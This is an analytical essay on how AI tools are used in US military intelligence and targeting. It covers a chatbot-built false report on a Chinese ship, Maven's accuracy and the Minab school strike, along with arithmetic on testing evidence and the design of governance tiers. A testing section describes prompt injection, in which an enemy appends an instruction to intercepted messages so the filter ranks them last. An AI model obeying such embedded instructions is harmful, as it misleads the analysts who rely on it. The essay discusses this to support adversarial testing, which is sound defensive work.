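In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, used AI again to format this as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off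 the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, so the account rests on those four people.

Using AI to write the report probably did more damage than using it to interpret the cargo manifest, which a hurried analyst without a chatbot could also have misread. Military readers treat the standard format as a sign that somebody has followed the analytic standards. An analyst who writes such a report by hand has to describe the sources, and may then notice that only a chatbot's answer supports the central claim. Software can fill in the same fields fluently however weak the evidence is.

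Officials had time to take a second look because boarding a ship takes hours to prepare and there was only one ship. They could hardly have done the same for a thousand targets in a day.

When many people share one model, its errors cluster, and a short trial can miss them. Suppose 1,000 target nominations a day rest on 1,000 unrelated judgements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. On at least 19 days in 20 there will be between 4 and 16 errors, so supervisors regularly see mistakes and learn to recognise them. Now suppose the nominations come in ten batches of 100, each resting on a single judgement by one model. The average is still 10 errors a day, but about nine days in ten have none, and on the other days 100 or more targets are wrong. A unit that tried this system for a week would have about an even chance of seeing no errors, and might well conclude that it was safe.

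A shared model also weakens the checks. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and work independently, together they will miss one in a hundred. If both consult the same model or database, they may together miss nearly one in ten. Until this year the language-model functions in the Maven Smart System, which had perhaps 80,000 users by then, ran on one company's models, according to CSIS. Emil Michael conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". It has since cleared eight vendors, but that helps only if people use one vendor's model to check another's and the two models do not start from the same faulty data.

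Software could speed up targeting without making checks hastier, but only up to a point. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and still give each one three times as much thought. This is the best argument for CSIS's view that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour. But an official whom CSIS quotes credits language models with a further fivefold increase in speed, and with fifty times the original number of targets, each would get only two-thirds as much thought as before. Cukor's percentages are only a rough impression. Gathering data by hand is also a kind of check, because a person who has to fetch the latest photograph of a building will probably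 look at it.

### What the 60% figure measures

One widely cited figure for Maven covers the second quantity in the formula, the share of items that are wrong. According to War on the Rocks, evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps found that, as of 2024, the software identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The corps had been trying the software on satellite images since 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in which a program scanned the images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

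The two percentages have circulated without basic details of the test, such as how many images the corps used, how hard they were and how long the analysts had to look at them. The meaning of "correctly" is also uncertain. It could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 vehicles in the images, so its main fault was missing enemy vehicles. It could also mean that 60 of every 100 labels were right, so the software was listing tractors as tanks, an error that, unlike a missed vehicle, leads directly to wrong strikes.

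Earlier figures for Maven show how little an accuracy percentage conveys on its own. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that the first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into its combat trials. But special operators in Somalia thought the early software useless and disconnected it, according to a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Even after a contractor helped them get some use out of it, more than half of its detections were wrong. The two figures may come from different months or counting methods, but a commander who had heard only the first would have badly misjudged the tool.

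Accuracy also varies with the environment. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to another review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy*. The team tried more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept about two dozen for use there. Accuracy also varies widely between language models. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from 2025 and newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so these rates are out of date, but the wide range suggests that one model's error rate is a poor guide to another's.

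No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. War on the Rocks calls the 2024 result the most recent available and adds that the Pentagon cannot independently measure whether the gap with human analysts has narrowed. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the corps's exercises of 2023–24, but gives no measurement. Image recognition has advanced a great deal in two years, so the 60% figure very probably understates the software's current accuracy. The program's managers may also have newer, classified figures.

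People review the labels before anyone acts on them, and many targets are buildings that intelligence agencies listed years ago, which no algorithm had to find. A 40% error rate therefore does not mean that 400 strikes go wrong on a day with 1,000 targets. A usable error rate would count the wrong targets that remain after all the checks, per thousand that commanders approved. No such figure is public for any American campaign that used Maven.

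### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By the Pentagon's count, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening day's pace.

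The Cipher Brief gives 13,000 as the number of targets, but War on the Rocks gives it as the number of strikes, and one target can take several strikes. If 13,000 is the number of strikes and each target took two on average, staff would have had to make about 6,500 decisions about what to hit. Errors of the kind considered here arise once per target, so estimating them requires the number of targets.

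Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps passed the Ukrainians at most 267 possible targets in a day during the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. A rise from 267 to 1,000 a day means the error rate had to fall by nearly three-quarters to keep the number of daily errors the same. Project Maven now claims to have reached 5,000 in a day, although it is unclear whether this counts targets nominated, planned or struck. Intelligence officials have also stated a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, they would make 24,000 decisions in a day, and 240 of them would be wrong at an error rate of 1%.

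Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His complaint is about strategy, but it is also relevant to error rates, because a command that measures itself by the number of targets struck counts wrong targets the same as right ones.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. O'Connor reports 156, including 120 children. Iranian officials gave higher totals in March, none of which the US government had confirmed at the time.

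Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg how the school became a target. The land had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose naval arm was high on the target list for the opening day. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. The site's entry still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven along with many others, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but in this case much of the work took several minutes.

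Some American intelligence analysts noticed the change. One recorded it as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that targeting staff use. According to Bloomberg's more detailed account, the warning seems never to have reached the people who chose the targets. O'Connor's article instead lists "ignored warnings" among the reported causes, which suggests that somebody read the warning and dismissed it.

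The Pentagon also had teams that mapped the civilians around a target. Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

The public accounts of the strike's causes come from sources with different interests, and it helps to keep them apart.

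| Alleged cause | The Pentagon, on the record | Unnamed officials, through the press | Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | No finding released | The database entry was years out of date | Says it is not responsible for the underlying data |
| Missed warnings | No finding released | A note from 2019 sat in an unconnected system | Says it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence |
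| Reliance on AI | No finding released | Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information | Says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

The evidence for outdated intelligence is the strongest, because commercial satellite images confirm it and it emerged early and independently. In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the *New York Times* that Central Command had used old Defense Intelligence Agency data (ARY News, *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack*, 2026). The evidence of over-reliance on AI consists of anonymous statements by investigators about what other people expected, and Bloomberg could not establish why staff had those expectations. The officials may also find it convenient to spread the blame among software, staffing cuts and an order from above.

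Palantir has a commercial interest in its answer, but the answer does not contradict the officials. Maven may have worked as its makers built it while its users relied on it for a check that it did not perform. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract. Each side could then assume that the other was checking for outdated entries. This is a failure of verification even if the software had no bugs. A test of Maven's object recognition would not have found it, because the missiles struck the building that planners had chosen.

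A United Nations fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly in September. It concluded that American forces had not taken every practicable step to check whether the building was a military target, as the law of war required, a failure it considered worse than negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd the same day were war crimes, though its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

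The Pentagon has still not published its own findings. When Hegseth announced the investigation in March, he said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The military then delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN account (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). By September, Bloomberg's sources were saying that the main report had been almost complete for several months. In October, other sources said that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The elections took place on 3 November, and the report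 was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished. The Senate's draft would also compel release, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

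### How much of the error was AI's

Armed forces struck the wrong places because of bad information long before they had AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that none of the databases officials had consulted contained the embassy's correct location. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the building before the raid, but it went ahead. The Minab case is closely similar, including a warning that failed to get through. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification, and Maven was not involved in that strike either.

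O'Connor also cites a disaster from before AI, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. This case fits the argument less well, because it is better evidence about people working with fast machines than about stale intelligence. The ship's Aegis combat system was itself an early machine for making fast decisions, and investigators concluded that it had performed as designed while its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress, according to Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*.

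Some people who worked on Maven argue that AI would have prevented past errors. One of them blamed the Kabul deaths on the delay in putting Maven's algorithms on drone cameras, Kraus reports. Nobody can test that claim about one strike, but Palantir's later work gives it some support. According to a person familiar with the work, the company added functions to Maven after Minab that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies. If so, software could have looked for stale entries before the war. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on military AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them.

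Lewis also thinks that wrong strikes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks will speed up such errors. This could happen without any single decision getting worse. Suppose that a database holds 13,000 targets, that one entry in every 1,000 is as out of date as the one for Minab, and that nobody catches such entries. A staff that prepares 100 targets a day will hit its first wrong one after about ten days on average, while a staff that prepares 1,000 a day will probably do so on the first or second day. If both work through the whole list without rechecking it, each makes 13 such errors. But after its first error, the slow staff has several months to recheck the 12,000 or so entries it has yet to strike, while the fast staff has less than a fortnight, so the faster system does more harm.

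Whether this describes Iran depends on what commanders would have done without Maven. With fewer targets on the first day, they might have left the school off the list, or they might have kept it because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority. If they would have struck the site anyway, using the same database under the same deadline, AI's share of the blame is small.

Logs would settle part of this. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a timestamp, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision. For Minab, they would need to know whether Maven's AI ranked the site or merely displayed an entry that a person had already chosen, and whether anyone opened a recent photograph. If nobody did, they would also need to know whether the person who chose the site had expected Maven to check one.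 The Pentagon's investigators may well have these records.

An experiment could show what would have happened with other tools, which logs cannot. Central Command could take several hundred old target files, plant stale entries in some of them, and divide them among comparable teams. Some teams would use Maven and others the older tools, and within each group half would get several minutes per list and half several hours. If the teams with Maven missed more planted entries than the others under the same deadline, the tool would be the cause, whereas if all the hurried teams missed about as many, the cause would be the deadline. Other teams could use Maven with Palantir's new checks to measure how much the checks help.

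The command could also review its past strikes. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a force that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Reviewers could draw a random sample of targets from the 38 days, compare images from before and after each strike, and count the targets that were not what the file said. They would need at least a few thousand, since a sample of a few hundred would probably miss errors as rare as one in 1,000. The same review of an earlier air campaign would show whether the error rate has risen or fallen since Maven. If Minab was the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000, the error rate was 0.1%, which would be excellent in almost any software trial. At 5,000 targets a day, the same rate would produce one such error about every five hours.

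## Deciding how much evidence each use needs

One wrong target in every 1,000 would be a serious matter on a strike list, but one wrong sentence in every 1,000 would hardly matter in a daily digest of the foreign press. An organisation adopting AI therefore has to decide, use by use, how much evidence it wants before people rely on a tool. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, the rule is that confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it. The ministry attached no numbers to this rule and leaves the judgement to whoever owns the risk. An official in that position could work through four steps:

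1. Describe the use by the decision that follows from it: who acts on the output, how soon, and with what other information.
2. Ask what the worst plausible error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether somebody could catch it cheaply beforehand.
3. Compare the harm that testing would prevent with the benefit that the delay would cost.
4. Turn the answer into a claim that testers can check, such as "misses fewer than one important message in five", and write down the conditions under which it has to hold.

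Assessment should focus on the use rather than the model, because one language model may do many kinds of work in the same building.

### Three uses

An analyst probably needs little evidence that an AI tool is reliable before using it to summarise foreign newspapers each morning. If the summary misreports a minister's speech, the analyst can correct it the next day. The articles are public, so checking a sentence takes a few minutes, though an analyst who doesn't read the language needs a linguist. Omissions are harder to catch because someone has to read the articles the software skipped, but a linguist could do that for a handful each week.

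The answer changes if other people build on the summary, as they did on the chatbot's account of the Chinese ship's cargo. A digest that other reports cite is a different use from one read for background, even if the software and the newspapers are the same.

Software that flags intercepted messages for an analyst can flag an irrelevant one, which wastes a minute of the analyst's time. It can also miss an important message without anyone noticing, and if that message warned of an attack, finding it a month later is no help. An agency can reduce the harm from missed messages by changing how it uses the software. If linguists keep reading messages from the telephone numbers they already follow, and the software only selects what they read in their remaining time, it cannot cause them to miss anything they would have found through those numbers.

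A tool that nominates strike targets needs the most evidence. A wrong nomination can kill people, which can't be undone, and checking a nomination properly takes a recent image, the history of the site and a person with time to look at both.

### A simple model of fielding now or testing first

Suppose a tool is worth B a week when it works and does L of harm a week when it is defective, both in the same unit, such as staff hours. It has probability q of being defective. A test takes T weeks, during which nobody uses the tool, and finds a defect with probability d. The organisation expects to replace the tool after H weeks.

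Fielding at once brings an expected benefit of (1−q)BH and an expected harm of qLH. Testing first leaves only H−T weeks of use, so the benefit falls to (1−q)B(H−T). The harm falls to q(1−d)L(H−T), because only the defects that the test missed go into service. Testing first is the better choice when the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it gives up:

*qL[H − (1−d)(H−T)] > (1−q)BT*

Suppose a tool provides 10 units of value a week if it has no defect, and there is a one in ten chance that it has one. A four-week test would find 80% of defects. Over a 26-week period that includes the test, the delay loses an expected 36 units of value. Testing is worth this delay if a defective tool would do more than about 17 units of harm a week. At 100 units a week, testing prevents an expected 216 units of harm. At 5 units a week, it prevents only 10.8, and the organisation should field the tool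 without the test.

Officials will probably argue most about the chance of a defect, but they rarely need to know it precisely. Testing is worth the delay if that chance is above about 2% when the harm is 100 a week, or above 27% when the harm is 5 a week.

The model leaves out false alarms. If the test also rejects one sound tool in ten, the expected loss from testing first rises from 36 to about 56, but neither answer changes. T should count only the weeks that testing adds to other delays. If testing adds none, even a small expected harm justifies the test.

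The model also assumes that a defective tool stays in service for the whole 26 weeks, but most organisations would notice the defect sooner. If monitoring withdraws a faulty tool within M weeks, fielding at once risks a harm of only qLM. Testing removes a share d of that harm, so its gain falls to qLMd. For the tool that does 100 of harm a week, withdrawal after two weeks reduces the gain to 16, which is less than the 36 lost through delay. Fielding early is then better unless withdrawal takes longer than four and a half weeks.

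This is the best argument for Hegseth's method of giving operators a tool early and fixing it within days. The method suits the press digest well, but it suits the intercept filter only if somebody regularly reads a sample of the messages the software ranked low. Otherwise faults would go undetected and M could be years.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Quick withdrawal limits harm that builds up week by week, but a wrong strike does all its harm at once. If a defective tool does an irreversible harm K before anyone can withdraw it, testing first saves qdK however good the monitoring is. With the same figures, testing is worth the wait once K exceeds 450, which equals 45 weeks of the tool's benefit. If that benefit is saved staff time, the deaths from a strike on a school far exceed this threshold.

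Monitoring is also slow compared with the pace of a modern air campaign. At the average rate of the war with Iran, about 4,800 strikes would take place in two weeks. The first sign of a fault may be a destroyed building, and investigators may need months to trace the cause. The law of war also requires an attacker to take feasible precautions in each attack, so a commander cannot excuse a skipped check by pointing to the tool's benefits elsewhere.

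Delay can also kill people, and those deaths are irreversible too. If drones are attacking a base, B includes the lives of the people on it. If B were 200 a week instead of 10, the four-week test would mean a loss of 720, and K would have to be above 9,000 to justify the test. Irreversible harm removes the discount that monitoring gives, but it still has to be weighed against the harm from delay.

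When officials lack evidence for a proposed use, they can often narrow it to one they have evidence for. JSP 936 requires teams to set bounds on a system's behaviour, which may be in space, time or function, so that they can better quantify its risks. For example, a base could let a new system fire only at drones below a certain height, over its own empty ground, and extend the area as test results come in.

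### How many trials a claim needs

Once officials have settled on a tolerable error rate, simple arithmetic gives the smallest test that can support it. If a tool fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. Testers commonly want this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a tool with a failure rate of p or worse would rarely pass by luck. Solving for n gives:

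*n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)*

A claim that the failure rate is under 10% needs 29 failure-free trials. A claim of under 1% needs 299, and a claim of under 0.1% needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the claimed limit on the failure rate.

Even a good tool can fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they run 473 trials instead, but they have to decide this before they start.

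For the press digest, 29 summaries without a serious error may be enough to begin with. A linguist could check them in a day, at 15 minutes each.

Linguists miss messages too, so the intercept filter should not have to pass a failure-free trial. JSP 936 suggests a better standard for a tool that replaces an existing method, which is to show that it is "globally at least equivalent". If the linguists find six in ten important messages and the software finds seven in ten, testers would need about 180 important messages to tell that difference from luck. At one important message in every 1,000, they would have to read 180,000 messages chosen at random to collect that many. Using old messages already known to be important would take less work, but it would bias the test against the software, because the linguists found nearly all of those messages themselves. The test set should consist of messages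 that some other source later showed to be important.

For target nominations, even 2,995 failure-free trials are not many, because the claim they support would still allow 13 wrong targets in 13,000. To support a claim of fewer than one in 13,000, testers would need about 39,000 failure-free trials, and somebody would have to establish what the building really was in each one. No realistic test of the software alone can support that claim.

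Testing the people who review the software's output can provide some of the evidence. Suppose testers show, with 299 trials, that the software is wrong less than 1% of the time. Reviewers then catch all 29 wrong nominations that the testers plant, which suggests that they miss fewer than one in ten. Together the results point to a combined error rate under 0.1% with 328 trials instead of 2,995, though with a little less confidence. This works only if reviewers catch the software's real mistakes as readily as the planted ones. For example, a reviewer who had checked the Minab site against the database that supplied it would have confirmed the error.

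All these counts assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers use 300 images from ten flights over one valley, and the software's errors depend mostly on the light and weather of each flight. They have in effect run ten trials, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

Tests that resemble real use are harder still to guarantee. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, explains that testers often need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. Algorithms can also fail in unexpected ways. And when an adversary designs inputs to deceive a model, the failure rate from a trial is no longer a reliable guide, because it is an average over the situations that testers happened to sample. For example, an enemy who discovers the one camouflage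 pattern in 1,000 that fools the software can paint it on every vehicle.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passed test. If a developer submits ten versions of a tool, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 299 trials without a failure. JSP 936 guards against a related danger by requiring separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a separate team. In principle, the trial count also restarts with each new version of a model, which makes a 30-day limit for fielding new models hard to meet.

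### How governments sort uses into tiers

Under the public rules in Britain and the United States, officials sort uses into tiers and attach approvals or safeguards to each. The rules do not prescribe numbers of trials. Under Britain's JSP 936, officials rate each use from minor to critical by the impact and likelihood of its risks. Large organisations within defence, such as the Army, deal with minor and moderate risks themselves. Major risks go to a department-wide committee. Severe and critical ones go to the second permanent under-secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. A separate rule on evidence requires teams to demonstrate performance with a confidence that fits the risk of failure.

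The American rules for civilian agencies have a single upper tier, called "high-impact". Under memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact and stop using it if it does not comply. The Biden-era rules had separate categories for rights and safety, and required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI decision, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025).

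These safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies, but the White House instructed officials to make the new policy for national security systems as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which Trump rescinded along with NSM-25, required agencies to show that AI suited a high-impact use better than the alternatives, test it in a realistic setting, and drop it if it failed. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time, but had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days. Each year the Pentagon and the intelligence community had to publish how many waivers they granted.

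The three uses would probably fall into these schemes as follows.

| Use | JSP 936 | M-25-21, if it applied | NSM-25 framework, until June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising foreign press | Outside the directive if staff use a common office tool and the risk is low | Not high-impact | High-impact if AI was the sole means of producing finished intelligence |
| Flagging intercepts | Covered, with a rating that depends on the mission | Probably not high-impact, since the analyst's own reading is the basis for what follows | High-impact if the flags strongly influenced whether an agency treated someone as a security threat |
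| Nominating a strike target | "Special attention", as AI in kinetic effects, and probably a high rating | High-impact if the nomination is a principal basis for the strike | High-impact on a similar test, with a ban on AI casualty estimates that lacked rigorous testing and trained oversight |

The intercept filter exposes a weakness in all three schemes. The analyst seems to make the decision, but the software has already filtered what the analyst will see. An official who considered how visible an error would be, as well as how severe, would give the filter a higher rating. None of the schemes includes visibility in the rating, at least in its public text. The toolkit British officials use for the rating is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide made with the ministry's research laboratory, and agencies in either country may have stricter internal rules.

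Since June, American programs have had to rely on other documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imaginary targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. It finds enough guidance for testing AI, but much of the AI-specific guidance is in supplements from the Pentagon's AI office, so a program office that read only the core testing guidance would miss it.

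### Gaming the tiers

Critics of tiers commonly object that people who want to field a tool will find a way to put it in a low one. JSP 936 makes this fairly easy because officials set the approval level by residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that lists "a person reviews every output" as a safeguard gets a lower rating, even if nobody has tested whether the reviewers catch anything. The American rule that human oversight does not lower the tier is better on this point. Officials could keep the British approach but count a safeguard only after testing it.

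Teams can also divide a use into parts that each seem harmless. Translating a message, ranking it and formatting a report may each look like office work, but together they can lead to a decision to board a ship. Describing a use by the decision that follows from it makes such splitting harder.

An agency could also avoid the safeguards by giving a system a label that exempts it. When OMB consulted on the Biden-era rules in 2023, a number of commenters feared that the definition of a national security system was so broad that agencies could use it to exempt their systems (OMB, 2024). M-25-21 exempts pilot programs "of limited scale and duration", and an agency could interpret both terms loosely.

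Waivers are the most open way around evidence requirements. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that Hegseth's January memorandum makes oversight negotiable instead of a baseline requirement, just as the Pentagon loses the contracting staff who would have to judge each exception. A waiver for a single system, with a written reason and an end date, is a sensible part of any tiered scheme. The danger is that nobody counts the waivers. The NSM-25 framework required a published count, and its replacement should too.

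An auditor can use the same arithmetic to check for gaming. If the auditor picks 59 low-tier uses at random, re-rates them from scratch and finds none in the wrong tier, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the agency's low-tier uses are misplaced. The sample is small enough to repeat every year, and teams that know about it have a reason to rate honestly.

Rules can fail even when everyone has given honest ratings. The NSM-25 framework banned intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs unless they carried a clear warning, and it was formally in force when the false report about the Chinese ship was sent. The rule may not have covered a report that also drew on intercepts, or the analyst may never have heard of it.

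The opposite complaint is that tiers are too wide, so harmless tools wait in the same queue as dangerous ones. If 400 uses are placed in the top tier and evaluators can do 50 full evaluations a year, the last will wait eight years. Officials will start granting waivers or signing forms without reading them long before then.

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how its AI directive, JSP 936, was working after a year, officials described implementation as "at a formative stage" and said that local teams managed most risks. They welcomed the directive's flexibility but warned that without proper assurance the ministry might use systems too soon or too late. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight difficulties in applying JSP 936, including judging whether evidence is adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance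 hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The same month, the Defence Secretary wrote to all defence staff urging them to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries, according to the ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Staff under that pressure will want to know how much evidence is enough, which the public part of the directive doesn't specify.

Reusing evidence would speed up approvals without lowering the standard of evidence. A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center would map test results onto similar uses, so that evaluators need not start afresh each time. M-25-21 similarly encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses. Reuse saves the most work for office tools, since a summariser tested on Russian newspapers in one command will do much the same job in another. For targeting software, evaluators would have to show that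 the old trials still resemble the new conditions. A change of season can be enough to make those trials irrelevant, as Maven's trouble with snow in Ukraine showed.

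## Testing a system before it is used

Once officials have decided how much evidence a use needs, testers have to produce it. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system does what its designers intended, usually in a laboratory and while they can still change it easily. In operational testing, ordinary users try it on realistic tasks to find out whether it helps them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives American developmental testers guidance on AI, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testers.

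For example, suppose a signals unit wants an intercept filter that ranks and translates text messages. Without it, 60 of every 100 important messages reach the linguists, who recognise nine in ten of those as important, so they find 54.

### From a claim to a result

The unit first writes down what the tool has to do, as claims that a test could prove wrong. "Better triage" is too vague, so the unit chooses two specific claims. The first is that when the tool and the linguists each pick the same number of messages to read, the tool picks more of the important ones. The second is that fewer than one in 20 of its translations contains a serious error, meaning one that changes who, where, when or whether. That rate would be far too high if the translations went straight into reports, but the unit can accept it because a linguist translates any message again before a report cites it.

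The unit then sets the pass marks before anyone sees a result. The tool must put at least 132 of 200 important messages into the pile. A tool no better than the linguists would reach that mark by luck about one time in 20, while one that finds seven in ten on average would reach it about nine times in ten. For translation, the unit allows at most one serious error in 93 messages.

If the unit set the marks afterwards, it could easily justify a pass. Suppose the tool finds only 128 of 200 important messages and the commander wants the tool by the end of the month. Somebody reviews the 72 it missed and decides that eight were not really important. The score is now 128 of 192, or 67%, just above the 66% pass mark. Each of the eight decisions may be defensible, but nobody checked whether any of the 128 messages the tool found were also unimportant.

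The test cases should come from the unit's own work. The Pentagon's manual separates the data that developers use to train and tune a model from two sets of test data. Developers and testers share one set, so that they measure the same thing. Only the testers have the other, the independent test set. It must not overlap with any data the developers have used, and it has to allow for faulty inputs and conditions new to the model. Intercepts suit this set because they are secret, so a vendor is very unlikely to have trained on them. The unit can mix its 200 important messages with 200,000 ordinary ones, which adds little work because only the software has to read them all.

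Some of the test cases should be attacks. A language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. An enemy who guesses that software is sorting their messages could end each one with an instruction to rank it last. An essay on AI assurance in The Cipher Brief recommends testing with injected instructions, poisoned documents and invented citations. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, warns that the Pentagon could field systems that perform well but are easy to attack, because security and operational testing run on separate tracks. The manual supports his warning for the early stages. Under its rules, testing of the model "may" include attacks, but they are compulsory only in live-fire testing, which covers how a system survives enemy action.

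In the laboratory, testers try the model alone and then inside the system that will run it, and the two results can differ. Testers following the manual look at the effects of compressing a model to fit other hardware, so a tool that did well on a data centre's computers needs another test on the unit's own. Suppose the tool passes after these tests, having put 146 of the 200 important messages into the pile and made one serious error in 93 translations.

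The tool may still make the unit worse at finding important messages. If the linguists go on recognising nine in ten of the important messages they open, they will find 66 of every 100 instead of 54. But a ranked list can tempt people to skim the lower half. If the linguists recognise only seven in ten, they will find 51, fewer than without the tool. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the general point that a system's technical measures may not track its performance in operations.

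The unit therefore needs a trial with its own linguists. Half work from the tool's ranking and half work as they do now, then they swap and work through fresh messages. Under the manual, testers measure accuracy, response time and workload, and whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it misbehaves. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants a standard tool for this kind of comparison. In March 2026 it asked companies for software that measures the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, including under stress and with a failing network (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*).

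The last step is to record what the tests did not cover, such as a dialect, a season or a kind of message, and to give each gap a review date and a named person responsible for it. Officials under pressure tend to skip this, but it is the part a commander who inherits the tool will need most.

### Putting the evidence into a case

Kapusta and colleagues (2025) offer a framework for organising all this. Its top-level claim is that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers break this claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

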